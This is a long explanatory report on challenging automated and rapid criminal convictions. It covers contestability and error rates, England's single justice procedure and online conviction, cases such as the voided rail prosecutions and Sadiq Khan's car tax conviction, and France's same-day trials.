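# Challenging automated decisions on criminal guilt and sentence when the defence has little time

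## What it means for a machine to decide guilt, and for a person to challenge it

Courts and prosecutors in several countries now use software when deciding whether a person is guilty of a crime or what the sentence should be. In one English procedure, a defendant can accept a conviction and a fixed fine online. Some prosecutions depend on the results of forensic programs, and some judges read risk scores before sentencing. Strictly speaking, an automated determination is a finding of guilt or a sentence that results from a computer process without a person weighing the case. Few systems fully meet that definition, but many more come close, either because the court treats the software's output as settled or because the procedure moves too fast for anyone to examine it.

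The science-fiction film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, shows an extreme case. In its near-future Los Angeles, an AI judge weighs the evidence, decides guilt and executes the defendant, all within 90 minutes. A reviewer for the broadcaster KQED noted that defendants in this court are guilty until proved innocent. The hero is a police officer accused of murdering his wife. According to Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, he starts with a "guilt score" of 97.5% and must lower it to 92% to avoid execution. He has no lawyer or jury, but he can search everyone's digital records for evidence, which many real defendants cannot do.

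That reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary criminal trial the prosecution has to establish guilt, and if it fails, the defendant should go free even if he presents no defence. In the film, a defendant who does nothing dies after 90 minutes, so any evidence he fails to find in that time counts against him, although missing evidence ordinarily helps the accused.

The 92% threshold would also condemn innocent people even if the software worked correctly. Suppose the scores are accurate, meaning that of every 100 people who score 92%, 92 are guilty. The other 8 are innocent and are condemned anyway. The proportion falls as the score rises (at 97.5% it is 1 in 40), so 8% is the worst case and the average over everyone executed would be lower. Fixing bugs would not save these people, because an accurate score of 92% already includes an 8% chance of innocence, and whoever chose the threshold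 accepted that some innocent people would be executed.

### What the accused has a right to

Two treaties set the minimum standards. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, France and Turkey, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds most of the world's states. Under Article 6(2) of the Convention and Article 14(2) of the Covenant, everyone charged with a criminal offence has the right to be presumed innocent until the state proves guilt according to law. Article 6(3)(b) of the Convention adds a right to "adequate time and facilities for the preparation of his defence". Article 14(3)(b) of the Covenant uses the same words and adds a right to communicate with a lawyer of one's own choosing. "Facilities" includes access to the material that the defence needs, so a month to prepare would not be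 enough if the defence had no material to examine. Neither treaty specifies a number of days or hours, and courts decide case by case whether the defence had adequate time.

The two texts also do not specify how strong the proof must be. In common-law countries the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no set percentage. Judges tend to explain it only briefly, for instance by telling jurors that they should be firmly convinced. Chakravarti argues that a machine deals with the quantity of uncertainty while jurors have to consider its quality, and she takes this as one reason why only humans should judge guilt. One can accept the distinction without accepting the conclusion. A single score of 5% doubt does not show whether the doubt rests on an unchecked phone record, which would be a reason to check the record, or remains after every available check.

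### Where the software sits

The nearest real counterpart to the film's court is the far milder "automatic online conviction", which English law has provided for since November 2023. Under section 16H of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, inserted by the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, a defendant who is offered this option and accepts it electronically is convicted by that acceptance alone. The Ministry of Justice, in *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, described the result as an instant conviction and a fine "without the involvement of a magistrate". The option is open only to adults and companies who plead guilty, and only for summary offences (minor ones that magistrates try) that carry no prison sentence and that ministers have named in regulations. Ministers planned to begin with travelling without a ticket on trains and trams and with unlicensed fishing, according to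 The Legal Education Foundation, which also records the government's position that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm".

That denial is partly right. The software doesn't weigh evidence or calculate a probability of guilt. It convicts on the defendant's own plea and applies a fine set by regulations, so mistakes come from the plea. Writing about a 2017 forerunner of the scheme, the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, imagined a person who has a complete defence because they gave their name and address, but who doesn't know this and pleads guilty because it seems easiest. Under the older paper procedure, a magistrate with a legal adviser at least considers such a case, whereas nobody in an automated process is in a position to notice the mistake.

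Another arrangement keeps the human court but lets a computer's output settle the question before it. This can happen through habit, or through a legal rule that presumes a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. The best-known example is the Post Office's prosecution of British branch managers over shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting system. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes how American courts can move towards the same arrangement with facial recognition and with software that interprets DNA samples. Judges and juries give such evidence weight, although many of the products have had no independent validation and developers usually resist disclosure unless a judge compels it. Independent studies found important flaws in some DNA programs after those programs had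 been used in thousands of cases. Moore and colleagues call an opaque system a witness that the defendant cannot cross-examine. A defendant who has no means of testing weighty evidence may be little better off than if the court treated it as conclusive.

Software can also advise. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launched a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts, the Emirati state news agency reported (WAM, *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026)). It analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, but the judge or prosecutor makes the final decision. Risk scores are similarly advisory, and use a number or a label such as "high risk" to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court.

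Advice is in principle the safest of these uses, but in practice its safety depends on what the judge does with it. A judge who has two minutes and a finished draft may sign the draft, in which case the software has in effect made the decision, although the record shows a human one. This can make the decision harder to challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that where a human has the last word, the person affected needs to understand both how the machine arrived at its recommendation and how the human used it. A judge can misuse a sound prediction or make up for a bad one, and the software's output won't show which happened.

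### What a challenge requires

Contestability is the practical ability of the person affected to have a decision re-examined and, if it is wrong, reversed. In a criminal case this takes six things:

1. Notice. The accused learns of the accusation, and of the software's part in it, before it is too late to respond.
2. Reasons. The accused learns what the decision rests on, in terms specific enough to dispute.
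3. Access to the evidence. This means the data about the accused, the program's output and enough about the program to test it, which sometimes includes the source code (the human-readable instructions in which experts look for faults).
4. Time. The defence time, which runs from learning of the accusation and its evidence to the moment of decision, has to be long enough to use that access.
5. An independent reviewer with the power to reverse the result.
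6. A remedy. Success clears the record, returns the fine or opens the cell.

Several of these match the barriers that *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) identifies in disputes over algorithmic decisions. A person may get no reasons, or get reasons but have no way to check them. There may be no forum, or a forum without standards for success, or a win that changes nothing. The list does not include notice and time as separate barriers. This omission is understandable for disputes over jobs, credit or housing, where the person usually knows about the refusal and can take months to fight it, but it matters a good deal for someone whose trial is this afternoon.

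Stewart also collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries, and compared outcomes by how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Among the resolved cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access and one of the 11 in which they had none. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that access helps challenges succeed. Lawyers tend to bring cases they can prove, a selection effect that Stewart acknowledges. The group without access is small, and one researcher did all the coding. Borderline cases counted as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims stayed general. Cases with only general claims would probably lose anyway, so the coding rule itself produces some of the association.

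The safer argument for the importance of access seems to be that one missing item on the list can make the others useless. The English online procedure is an example. Under section 16M of the amended Act, a magistrates' court may set aside (cancel) an automatic conviction that appears unjust, either on application or on its own initiative. A single magistrate can grant an application, but only a larger bench can refuse one, after the parties have had the chance to attend and speak. This is generous provision for a reviewer and a remedy, but it does nothing for the person in the Law Gazette's example, who does not know that a defence exists and so never applies. Fair Trials, a campaign group, objected to the original proposal on related grounds. It said that defendants would see the charge and evidence on a screen and have 21 days to accept the fixed penalty, without sufficient safeguards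 to ensure that they got legal advice.

### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

Much of the research on helping people respond to automated decisions concerns recourse rather than contesting the decision. For example, a bank's software rejects a loan, and the applicant learns that paying off an existing debt would lead to approval next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct and changes their own circumstances, while someone contesting it believes it was wrong about them and wants it changed. Huang and Grote distinguish them by time, since recourse aims at a future decision and contestability at a past one. They add that recourse assumes cooperation, while a challenge is adversarial, because the institution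 may prefer that nobody finds the error.

The same information rarely serves both recourse and a challenge. Advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. The strongest ground for a challenge is often that the decision relied on a characteristic the person cannot change and the decision-maker should not have used, such as race. An institution that chooses which explanation to give can therefore offer advice that seems helpful while leaving out the fact that would overturn its decision.

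Recourse makes almost no sense for a finding of guilt, because a defendant cannot change whether he was at the scene. It makes somewhat more sense for a risk score, which a defendant might lower by finding work or completing a treatment programme, but that does not correct a score that is high because a clerk entered another man's conviction. The film blurs the difference between recourse and challenging a decision. Its hero is trying to show that the court is wrong, but the court treats him like a loan applicant who needs to improve his score.

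### Why an explanation may give no ground for a challenge

Knowing why the software decided as it did is often not enough to show where it went wrong. In Stewart's simple example, someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but still cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it.

Freiesleben and colleagues make the stronger claim that even a good explanation usually falls short. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. A school that uses software to detect cheating, for example, wants to fail the students who cheated. It cannot observe cheating directly, so it fails any student whose probability of having cheated, given the recorded facts, is above a threshold. A decision is *normatively* incorrect if it misjudges what the student actually did. It is *epistemically* incorrect if it departs from what the recorded facts warrant, as when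 the threshold is 90% and the software estimates 95% but the true probability is 60%. An honest student whose probability is correctly calculated as above the threshold suffers a normative error but not an epistemic one. The same is true of an innocent man with an accurately calculated guilt score of 94%, who would find no mistake in the calculation however long he studied it.

The usual form of explanation is the counterfactual, which gives a small change in the facts that would have altered the result. Suppose a program flags a cashier for theft after 12 unexplained shortfalls in the till, and the explanation is that 11 would not have triggered the flag. The cashier may reasonably object that 11 and 12 are too close to justify opposite treatment. If that is right, the program has misjudged one of two nearly identical people, but perhaps its mistake was not flagging a colleague with 11.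 Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, even if the person is right about what counts as similar treatment, the conflict establishes only that the program is wrong about their case or a similar one. A list of the factors that pushed the score up or down gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. If a factor pushes in an implausible direction, this shows at most that the program's probability for some similar case is wrong, possibly by too little to change any decision.

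They identify other kinds of evidence that can justify reversal. The most straightforward is proof that the data contain a mistake and that the program gives the opposite result with the correct entry. To get this proof, the accused needs to see the data and have the program rerun. Another is evidence from outside the data, such as the student's dated drafts and version history or the criminal defendant's alibi. This is the only one of their grounds that can help the innocent man with the accurate score of 94%, and it works only if the reviewer can consider facts for which the program has no field.

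A less familiar ground for challenging a decision is that equally good models disagree about it. Developers could usually have built many versions of a program that perform about equally well overall and differ only in minor or arbitrary design choices. Suppose that of 100 such versions, 70 flag the defendant and 30 do not. If the facts warrant a flag, 30 versions are wrong, and if they do not, 70 are, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The result therefore depends a lot on chance, although this does not show that the defendant is innocent. A defendant cannot discover the role of chance from an explanation of the one version that the authorities happened to use.

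These arguments come from lending and cheating detection, where the person complaining has to persuade the institution. A criminal defendant should not have to prove the decision wrong, because the prosecution must prove guilt. Evidence of errors in similar cases, though too weak to overturn a loan refusal, might therefore be enough to raise a reasonable doubt, at least where the program's output is the main evidence. Huang and Grote allow for something similar when they distinguish the information needed to trigger a review from the information needed to overturn the result. But even the lower standard only helps if someone can question the program before the court relies on it, and rerunning a program or building alternative versions takes at least several days.

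### Two error rates

Developers often respond to doubts about a single result by citing the program's overall accuracy. That figure is easy to misread because "error rate" can mean two different things. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a process marks as guilty. The wrongful share is the share of people marked guilty who are innocent. A convicted person, or a judge reviewing convictions, mostly wants to know the wrongful share, but developers tend to publish the false positive rate.

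Take a test that catches 95% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent, and use it on two groups.

| | 1,000 people already accused | 100,000 people screened |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 900 | 100 |
| Innocent | 100 | 99,900 |
| Guilty people flagged (95%) | 855 | 95 |
| Innocent people flagged (5%) | 5 | 4,995 |
| Wrongful share | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 4,995 of 5,090 (98%) |

Both columns use the same test, with the same false positive rate, and differ only in the proportion of guilty people in the group. If *g* is that proportion, the wrongful share is 0.05(1 − *g*) divided by 0.05(1 − *g*) + 0.95*g*. When 5% of the group are guilty, half of the people flagged are innocent. For the wrongful share to fall to 8%, the figure at the film's threshold, about 38% of the group would have to be guilty.

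So a defendant learns little from hearing that a program is "95% accurate" unless they also know how they came to be checked by it. If the police already had a witness and a motive, the left-hand column may be the better guide. If the defendant's name came from a search of a whole customer base or phone network, the right-hand column is likely to be the better guide, and the court should want independent evidence before convicting. We can't tell which column applies from the number of convictions later overturned, because that number includes only the errors that somebody had the notice, evidence and time to prove.

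## Conviction without a hearing in England and Wales

Since April 2015 a single magistrate in England and Wales has been able to try minor criminal cases alone and in private, by reading the file. Parliament introduced this single justice procedure to save money on cases such as untaxed cars and unpaid train fares, where the accused often did not attend court. Prosecutors used it 780,383 times in 2024.

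A magistrate, not software, decides the verdict, but many of the charges start from an entry in a database. The magistrate has little time to decide whether that entry proves an offence and usually hears nothing from the accused. Automatic online conviction would remove the magistrate.

### From the charge to the conviction

A case begins when a prosecutor sends the accused a written charge, a single justice procedure notice and the evidence. The prosecutor may be the police, a train company or the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which registers vehicles and collects vehicle tax. The procedure covers only adults and companies charged with summary offences that carry no prison sentence.

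The accused then has 21 days to reply. If they plead not guilty or ask for an ordinary hearing, the case moves to open court. If they plead guilty or don't reply, it stays with the single magistrate.

Under section 16A of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, the magistrate may read only the papers the prosecutor served and anything the accused has written to seek a lighter sentence. The magistrate hears no oral evidence and need not sit in open court. If the accused turns up, the magistrate must proceed as though the accused were absent.

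Silence does not count as a guilty plea, so the magistrate still has to find the offence proved, but only the prosecutor has contributed to the file. Estimates commonly suggest that about seven in ten people charged never reply, which would mean that more than half a million people were tried in 2024 without responding. Some are guilty and see no point in answering. Others never received the notice or could not understand it, and the magistrate cannot tell these groups apart.

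Magistrates also work quickly. According to *Sadiq Khan convicted of failing to tax car he ‘does not own’*, a report by the British radio station LBC, they decide hundreds of cases a day and sometimes spend less than a minute on one. At 300 cases in a six-hour sitting, each would get 72 seconds. Some days are less full. IBTimes UK's *Outrage as 86-Year-Old With Parkinson's Convicted Over Unpaid DVLA Car Tax* describes a magistrate in Lincoln who dealt with 61 car tax cases on one day in 2026 and ordered payments of almost £25,000. A minute may well be enough to read a one-page statement that a car had no tax, but it is probably not enough to notice that the address looks odd, and nobody present knows the defendant.

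Before convicting, a magistrate who thinks the procedure is unsuitable for a case can legally stop and summon the defendant to an ordinary hearing. After a conviction, the defendant's options depend on what they knew and how they pleaded.

A person convicted without knowing about the case can make a statutory declaration of when they first learned of it, normally within 21 days of that date. This is a formal statement, and lying in it is a crime. The declaration makes the trial void but leaves the charge in place, so the case starts again and the person can plead not guilty.

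Someone who received the notice and ignored it cannot truthfully make that declaration. They can appeal to the Crown Court, or ask the magistrates to reopen the case under section 142 of the 1980 Act. The higher courts have read section 142 narrowly, as a power to correct mistakes rather than to review generally whether the decision was right.

A person who pleaded guilty is in the weakest position, because they can appeal against the conviction only if the plea was "equivocal". This means roughly that they admitted the offence while saying something inconsistent with guilt. In the single justice procedure, the inconsistent statement is usually on the form or in an accompanying letter.

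### Why prosecutors do not read the letters

Many defendants who plead guilty send the court a letter explaining what happened. The Independent's *Pensioner with dementia convicted over unpaid car insurance* explains that prosecutors such as the DVLA do not routinely see these letters because of how the procedure is designed. Prosecutors are supposed to bring a case only if it is in the public interest, and they can drop a case that no longer is, but they make that judgement before the defendant has written anything.

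The magistrate does see the letter but has less power to act on it. Luck points out in *Outrage as pensioner, 91, with Alzheimer's convicted* that a magistrate who doubts that a prosecution is in the public interest can adjourn and notify the prosecutor. This takes extra work in a process built for speed, and the magistrate in that case does not appear to have done it. She convicted a man with Alzheimer's disease whose car was uninsured for 11 days while it was parked on a drive and his family was selling it.

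Three other cases from 2026 are similar. A magistrate convicted a 77-year-old man with severe dementia over insurance for a car he had stopped driving. Another magistrate convicted an 86-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose daughter had missed a £20 tax renewal while moving house. He had already paid an £80 penalty and thought this settled the matter. De Wolfe reports a third case in *Grieving widow convicted after DVLA prosecute*, that of a woman who owed £35.84 in tax on the car of her husband, who had just died. She wrote that she did not drive, had never owned a vehicle and struggled with official English.

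In all four cases the magistrate gave a discharge instead of a fine. An absolute discharge carries no punishment, and a conditional one carries none unless the person offends again within a set period. The magistrates had presumably read the letters and believed them, so more careful reading would not have prevented these convictions. It might have helped if the letters had reached someone at the DVLA with the authority to withdraw the prosecutions. Journalists picked out these four cases, so the cases are not evidence of how often this happens among the hundreds of thousands of others.

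Two of them raise a more basic doubt about whether the defendant pleaded guilty at all. The son of the man with Alzheimer's ticked the guilty box for his father. The brother of the man with dementia did the same, while explaining that he was still trying to obtain power of attorney, the legal authority to act for him. Section 16A lets the court proceed on a guilty plea if "the accused" has served written notice of it. It is hard to see how a man who cannot manage his affairs served that notice through a brother who did not yet have authority to act for him.

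The brother also wrote that he and the defendant had agreed in spring 2025, some months before the offence, that he would buy the car. If the sale had gone through before the offence, the defendant may no longer have been the car's keeper, and the letter would have contained a defence as well as an excuse. A lawyer would have asked about this, but on the form, anything sent with a guilty plea counts as a request for a lighter sentence.

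### Rail prosecutions that the companies had no power to bring

In 2024 the Department for Transport told the Ministry of Justice that four train companies had for several years been using the single justice procedure for offences it did not cover. The Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, took six passengers' cases as test cases and gave his ruling on 15 August. He wrote in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie* that the same defect affected more than 74,000 cases.

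The prosecutions were invalid because the train companies were not authorised to start them by written charge. Only a body that ministers have authorised can begin a case this way. A 2016 order authorised train companies to do so for "railway offences", which it defined as offences under railway byelaws and one local fare offence from Tyne and Wear. The companies had instead charged passengers under section 5 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which covers failing to produce a ticket and deliberately avoiding a fare. The order does not include that section. If the companies had charged the same passengers under the byelaws, the prosecutions would have been valid.

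By the hearing the companies had conceded all this, and the dispute was about the remedy. They suggested that the court could set aside the convictions under section 142. They would then offer no evidence, and the passengers would be acquitted. Goldspring thought this arguable but preferred to declare the cases a nullity, as if they had never happened. He reasoned that section 142 is for valid prosecutions in which something later goes wrong. Here the companies had no power to issue the charge, so there was no valid case to send back for a new decision. An acquittal would also have been misleading for some passengers, who in his view would undoubtedly have been found guilty by the normal route.

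Declaring the cases void was also more practical, because a court can do this for a whole batch at one hearing, whereas section 142 requires notice to the parties and a listing at the original court for each case. A past guilty plea made no difference, because a defendant cannot give a court jurisdiction it lacks. The companies accepted that they should refund fines and costs.

Goldspring put the number of cases in which a company had prosecuted unlawfully at over 74,000, while LBC later put the number of overturned convictions at around 59,000. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the figures measure different things. Goldspring's included cases that had not yet been heard, and a prosecution can also end in withdrawal or acquittal. LBC's covers only convictions, after the courts had dealt with the cases. It is also possible that the earlier figure was an overestimate. The ruling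 voided only the six test cases, and the rest needed separate declarations.

Neither total measures how many innocent people the procedure convicts, and the defect had nothing to do with whether a passenger had a ticket. The episode shows how long an error can last when nobody has much reason to look for it. A passenger could have spotted the problem by comparing an Act with an order, both of them public, but few people would pay a lawyer to do so when the maximum fine for failing to show a ticket is £500. On the day of the ruling, only one of the six passengers had a lawyer in court, and the other five did not attend. Magistrates, who have legal advisers, had passed the same defective charge tens of thousands of times. Because every case followed the same template, a separate human decision in each one added almost no protection.

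Rail passengers can appeal against a penalty fare, and once the appeal has been decided, regulations bar the company from prosecuting over the same journey. Both companies agreed that any prosecution brought after a failed appeal was invalid. Goldspring declined to rule on this related point because it did not arise in any of the six cases, but he noted that further hearings might be necessary.

### The mayor and the Nissan Micra

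On 18 August 2026 a magistrate in Herefordshire convicted Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, of keeping an untaxed car, a 24-year-old Nissan Micra that did not belong to him. Khan had not entered a plea. The magistrate fined him £220 and ordered him to pay £85 in costs and £35.84 in unpaid tax.

The DVLA's case rested on its register, which listed Khan's name and date of birth against the car. The tax had run out in September 2025, and someone recorded the car as untaxed on 24 January. The DVLA wrote to ask Khan to confirm who owned the car. Khan chairs Transport for London, which has offices at 5 Endeavour Square in Stratford, but the letters went to 9 Endeavour Square, a nearby building. The DVLA received no answer and prosecuted.

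Khan's office said he was the victim of a scam, and that people had falsely named him as a vehicle's owner before. Some motorists had threatened to register cars in his name in protest at his expansion of London's charging zone for polluting vehicles. The Press Association, a news agency, saw the court records, and the conviction became national news in early September. Within days the DVLA agreed to withdraw the case. LBC's *Sadiq Khan's car tax conviction is withdrawn* reported that Hereford magistrates would formally reopen and end it at a hearing the same day.

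The presumption that a computer worked properly, which proved disastrous in the Post Office prosecutions, would hardly have mattered here, because the DVLA's computer correctly returned the false details somebody had entered. The magistrate had a record naming a keeper, proof that the agency had posted its letters, and no reply, so a conviction was the natural result. A magistrate who took more time might also have convicted him, unless she had recognised the name or looked up the address.

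A defendant without Khan's fame might not have learned of the conviction until a bailiff arrived or money was deducted from their wages, since the demand for the fine would probably have gone to the same wrong building as the earlier letters. They could then have made a statutory declaration and got the trial cancelled, but they would still have faced the original charge, with the false entry still on the register.

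They would then have had to plead not guilty and contest the entry. In law the DVLA must prove who kept the car, but in practice its record would stand unless the defendant cast doubt on it. People have no paperwork for a car they have never owned, and the useful evidence, such as the form that put their name on the register, would be in the DVLA's files. The defendant would need to know to ask for it. UKNIP's *Sadiq Khan convicted and fined over untaxed Nissan Micra* also mentions asking the DVLA to withdraw the prosecution. Anyone can do this, but an ordinary letter is unlikely to get an answer as quickly as a national news story.

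Distance can make a challenge even harder. Any magistrates' court may try any of these cases. A court in Leicester convicted the man with Alzheimer's, who lives in Dorset, and one in Barrow-in-Furness convicted the widow from near Chesterfield. Legal aid is rarely available for offences that cannot lead to prison, and a solicitor could easily charge more than £340.84. I suspect many people in this position would be tempted simply to pay. That would leave them with a conviction and a stranger's car still registered in their name, which could lead to another conviction.

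### Conviction by accepting an offer

Automatic online conviction builds on the single justice procedure. The accused must first receive the same written charge and notice. If ministers have listed the offence in regulations, the prosecutor can then offer automatic conviction electronically. Under sections 16G to 16M of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, a person who accepts the offer pleads guilty and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty. The software checks only that someone has accepted and does not assess the evidence.

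Under section 16G of the Act, a notification "purporting to be given by" the accused or their lawyer counts as the accused's own. This is convenient for the court, which cannot see who is typing. But relatives already fill in paper forms for people with dementia, and a stranger put a car in Khan's name, so someone other than the accused could plausibly submit the acceptance.

Regulations fix the fine, the surcharge and any driving licence penalty points for each offence. They can set different fines for different circumstances, but nobody adjusts the fine to the offender's income, as a magistrate would. Only compensation and prosecution costs involve individual judgement, and the prosecutor decides both. It can set compensation up to a maximum in the regulations, and its own costs with no maximum in the Act. The offender then has 28 days to pay.

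Defendants are also meant to have a cooling-off period, which the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) describes as a short time in which they can withdraw their agreement. The Act does not mention this period, and it leaves the rules of court to determine when a conviction takes effect.

Once the conviction has taken effect, the remaining remedy is for a magistrates' court to set it aside as "unjust", which these sections do not define. Only a larger bench can refuse to set it aside. The charge survives, as it does after a statutory declaration, so the prosecutor can continue with the case. If the amount of a penalty is unjust, a court can also replace it with any sentence it could have given after an early guilty plea.

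This is better protection than a person gets after pleading guilty on paper. That person can appeal against conviction only if the plea was equivocal, and otherwise depends on the narrow power to correct mistakes. Parliament seems to have allowed more room for second thoughts where no magistrate considered the case before conviction. The court's power to act unprompted may add little, since it is not obvious how the court would learn of an unjust conviction if the convicted person did not report it.

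### Whether innocent people would accept

The government consulted on the scheme in 2016. Most respondents agreed with it and 20% disagreed, some because no judge would be involved and some because they thought defendants should have a court hearing. The government replied that the scheme was limited and was only for defendants who had no mitigating circumstances to offer. Everyone else could still go before a magistrate. The ministry later promised instructions on every screen and help by telephone.

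That answers people who want a hearing and know it. It does less for an innocent person who would rather get the matter over with. Suppose, using invented figures, that pleading guilty costs £150 in total, going to court means losing £100 in pay, and a defendant who loses there must pay £500. With a chance *p* of losing, the expected cost of fighting is £100 + £500*p*, which is more than £150 whenever *p* is above 10%. An innocent passenger who is 85% sure of winning would therefore save £25 on average by pleading guilty.

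The calculation leaves out the criminal record, and a passenger who thinks of the charge as a kind of parking ticket might overlook it too. Paper guilty pleas and the on-the-spot criminal fines that French police issue create the same temptation. An online offer makes it stronger, because accepting takes less effort and the person knows in advance exactly how much they will pay. The cooling-off period helps people who regret accepting too quickly, but not the person in the Law Gazette's example, because nothing happens during it that would alert them to their defence.

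The savings also depend on extending the scheme. The ministry expected to lose £168,000 of income at first and to save money later, as it added more offences. It planned to review the scheme within two years with a view to expanding it. The train, tram and fishing offences it chose to start with are simple. Objections to the scheme are stronger for offences where a defence is common or hard to recognise.

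### A law that has probably convicted nobody

The automatic procedure cannot apply to an offence until regulations name it, and both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations in draft. The ministry prepared a draft in 2024 naming the three offences, but its memorandum has Xs in place of the number a finished instrument would have. There is no sign that ministers ever made the regulations, and no known conviction under section 16H, which was still in force in May 2026.

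On present evidence, the one English procedure that would convict people without any human decision on the case appears never to have been used. No case is known, although that is not proof, particularly because these convictions would take place without a hearing. But the ministry had promised to publish figures on how many people received the offer, accepted it or changed their minds, and a working scheme should have produced at least those figures. The failures that have occurred were all in cases that went through a magistrate.

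Failing to produce a train ticket is the first offence in the draft, and many of the passengers in the rail cases ruled void had faced that charge. An online system that checked for a charge, a notice and an acceptance would presumably have let the defective charges through. Magistrates also let them through, so automation would have removed little protection against that kind of error. More would be lost in a case like the widow's, where a magistrate read the letter and decided against a fine.

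### Reform and the right of appeal

The government has considered changing the single justice procedure since March 2025, when it opened a consultation on private and other non-police prosecutors. The Justice Gap's *Government announces overhaul of private prosecutions* (2025) credits a long campaign by Tristan Kirk, the courts correspondent of the London *Evening Standard*. The proposals included a binding code of practice, inspections, and sanctions for prosecutors who fall short. They would also make prosecutors consider a defendant's mitigation before a case goes ahead, the change that might have spared the pensioners and the widow.

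Few people seem to oppose that last proposal. The Magistrates' Association had already recommended it, and the DVLA told ministers in spring 2025 that it would support the change. The consultation closed that May. In January 2026 the government was still assessing the responses, and in July IBTimes UK could find no announcement on whether reform would go ahead. The procedure was still under review when Khan's conviction became news.

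In October the government responded to a separate review of the criminal courts by the retired judge Brian Leveson. The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), covers video hearings from police stations, new staff to manage cases and more broadcasting from courts, but does not mention the single justice procedure.

The Courts and Tribunals Bill would make magistrates' decisions harder to appeal. At present, as the MP Jess Brown-Fuller explained in Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate* (2026), a defendant has an automatic right to appeal a conviction or sentence to the Crown Court, where a judge and two magistrates hear the appeal. Clause 7 would require the defendant to apply in writing first, and a Crown Court judge would decide whether the appeal could go ahead. The law reform charity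 JUSTICE adds that the Crown Court would no longer rehear the whole case and would consider only the issues for which it had given permission.

In the committee debate published as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 7*, supporters of the clause argued for consistency, pointing out that magistrates' courts are the only criminal courts whose decisions can be appealed without permission. They also cited evidence that victims may be unwilling to go through a second trial.

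Neither argument fits the single justice procedure well. There is seldom a victim who has given evidence, and there has been no first trial in the ordinary sense. Someone convicted in the Crown Court who seeks permission to appeal has usually had a lawyer and a recorded hearing, while someone convicted on the papers may have had neither. For a person who received the notice but was too ill or confused to answer it, an appeal can be the first time anyone hears their side. Under the Bill, they would have to make a persuasive case in writing to get that far, even though they may have been convicted because they failed to deal with paperwork.

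The Bill would have less effect on people who never knew about their case, because they can make a statutory declaration, which does not depend on the Crown Court. It would also change little for people who pleaded guilty, because they mostly cannot appeal against conviction now.

In June the House of Commons Justice Committee, in *MPs warn of 'unrealistic' demands on magistrates' courts*, asked the government to consider delaying the appeal changes. It was concerned that the Bill would also send more serious and complex cases to magistrates, and it wanted time to see the effects. On 4 October the government dropped its plan for more Crown Court trials by a judge alone, but the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced no retreat on appeals. The Bill moved to the House of Lords in mid-October, and by the end of November JUSTICE had published a briefing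 for the Bill's report stage there, one of the last stages before a bill becomes law.

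## Same-day trials and on-the-spot criminal fines in France

French courts can try a person for a criminal offence on the day he leaves police custody. In this procedure, called immediate trial (*comparution immédiate*), judges hear the accused in public with a lawyer beside him, and no software suggests a verdict. An English defendant convicted on the papers has no such hearing, so immediate trial helps to isolate the effect of having little time. France also has a much less formal procedure, in which a police officer uses a handheld device to issue a fixed fine for a criminal offence. No judge sees the case unless the recipient contests the fine.

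### From police custody to judgment

The case usually starts with a phone call from the police to a prosecutor. In the nine courts studied in *Une justice dans l'urgence* (Bastard, Mouhanna and Ackermann, 2005), the prosecutor decided at once whether to drop the case, summon the suspect for a later date or send him for immediate trial. The official reason for this was to hold the hearing sooner after the offence.

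Police can normally hold a suspect for 24 hours, and a prosecutor can extend this to 48. The suspect may speak to a lawyer privately for 30 minutes at the start. At that stage the lawyer can read the suspect's own statements but not the rest of the file. The lawyer can read the whole file only when the police bring the suspect before the prosecutor, often on the day of the trial. A duty lawyer may have several clients in the same session. In the few hours left, the lawyer has to read each file, meet each client and try to get a payslip or proof of address from somebody outside.

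Article 395 of the code of criminal procedure (published in translation by French Business Law) allows immediate trial if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison, or at least six months if the police caught the suspect in the act. The accused stays in custody until the hearing, which must take place the same day. If the court cannot sit that day, a judge can detain the accused for up to three working days.

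Hearings last 29 minutes on average, according to LDH (2018), a leaflet by the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme, although the accused may face up to ten years in prison. According to an older official document defending the procedure, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the average speaking time was 6 minutes for the victim's side, 6 for the prosecutor and 8 for the defence. The same document also notes that a lawyer is compulsory, and that the judges can order further enquiries or pass a complicated case to an investigating judge.

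The most important safeguard is the accused's right to refuse a trial that day. The court must then postpone the case. The old rule set a delay of two to six weeks, which a 2023 government bill replaced with a single range of four to ten weeks. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale who tried to remove the change objected that it lengthened the wait. Until the trial, the court can release the accused, place him under supervision or send him to prison.

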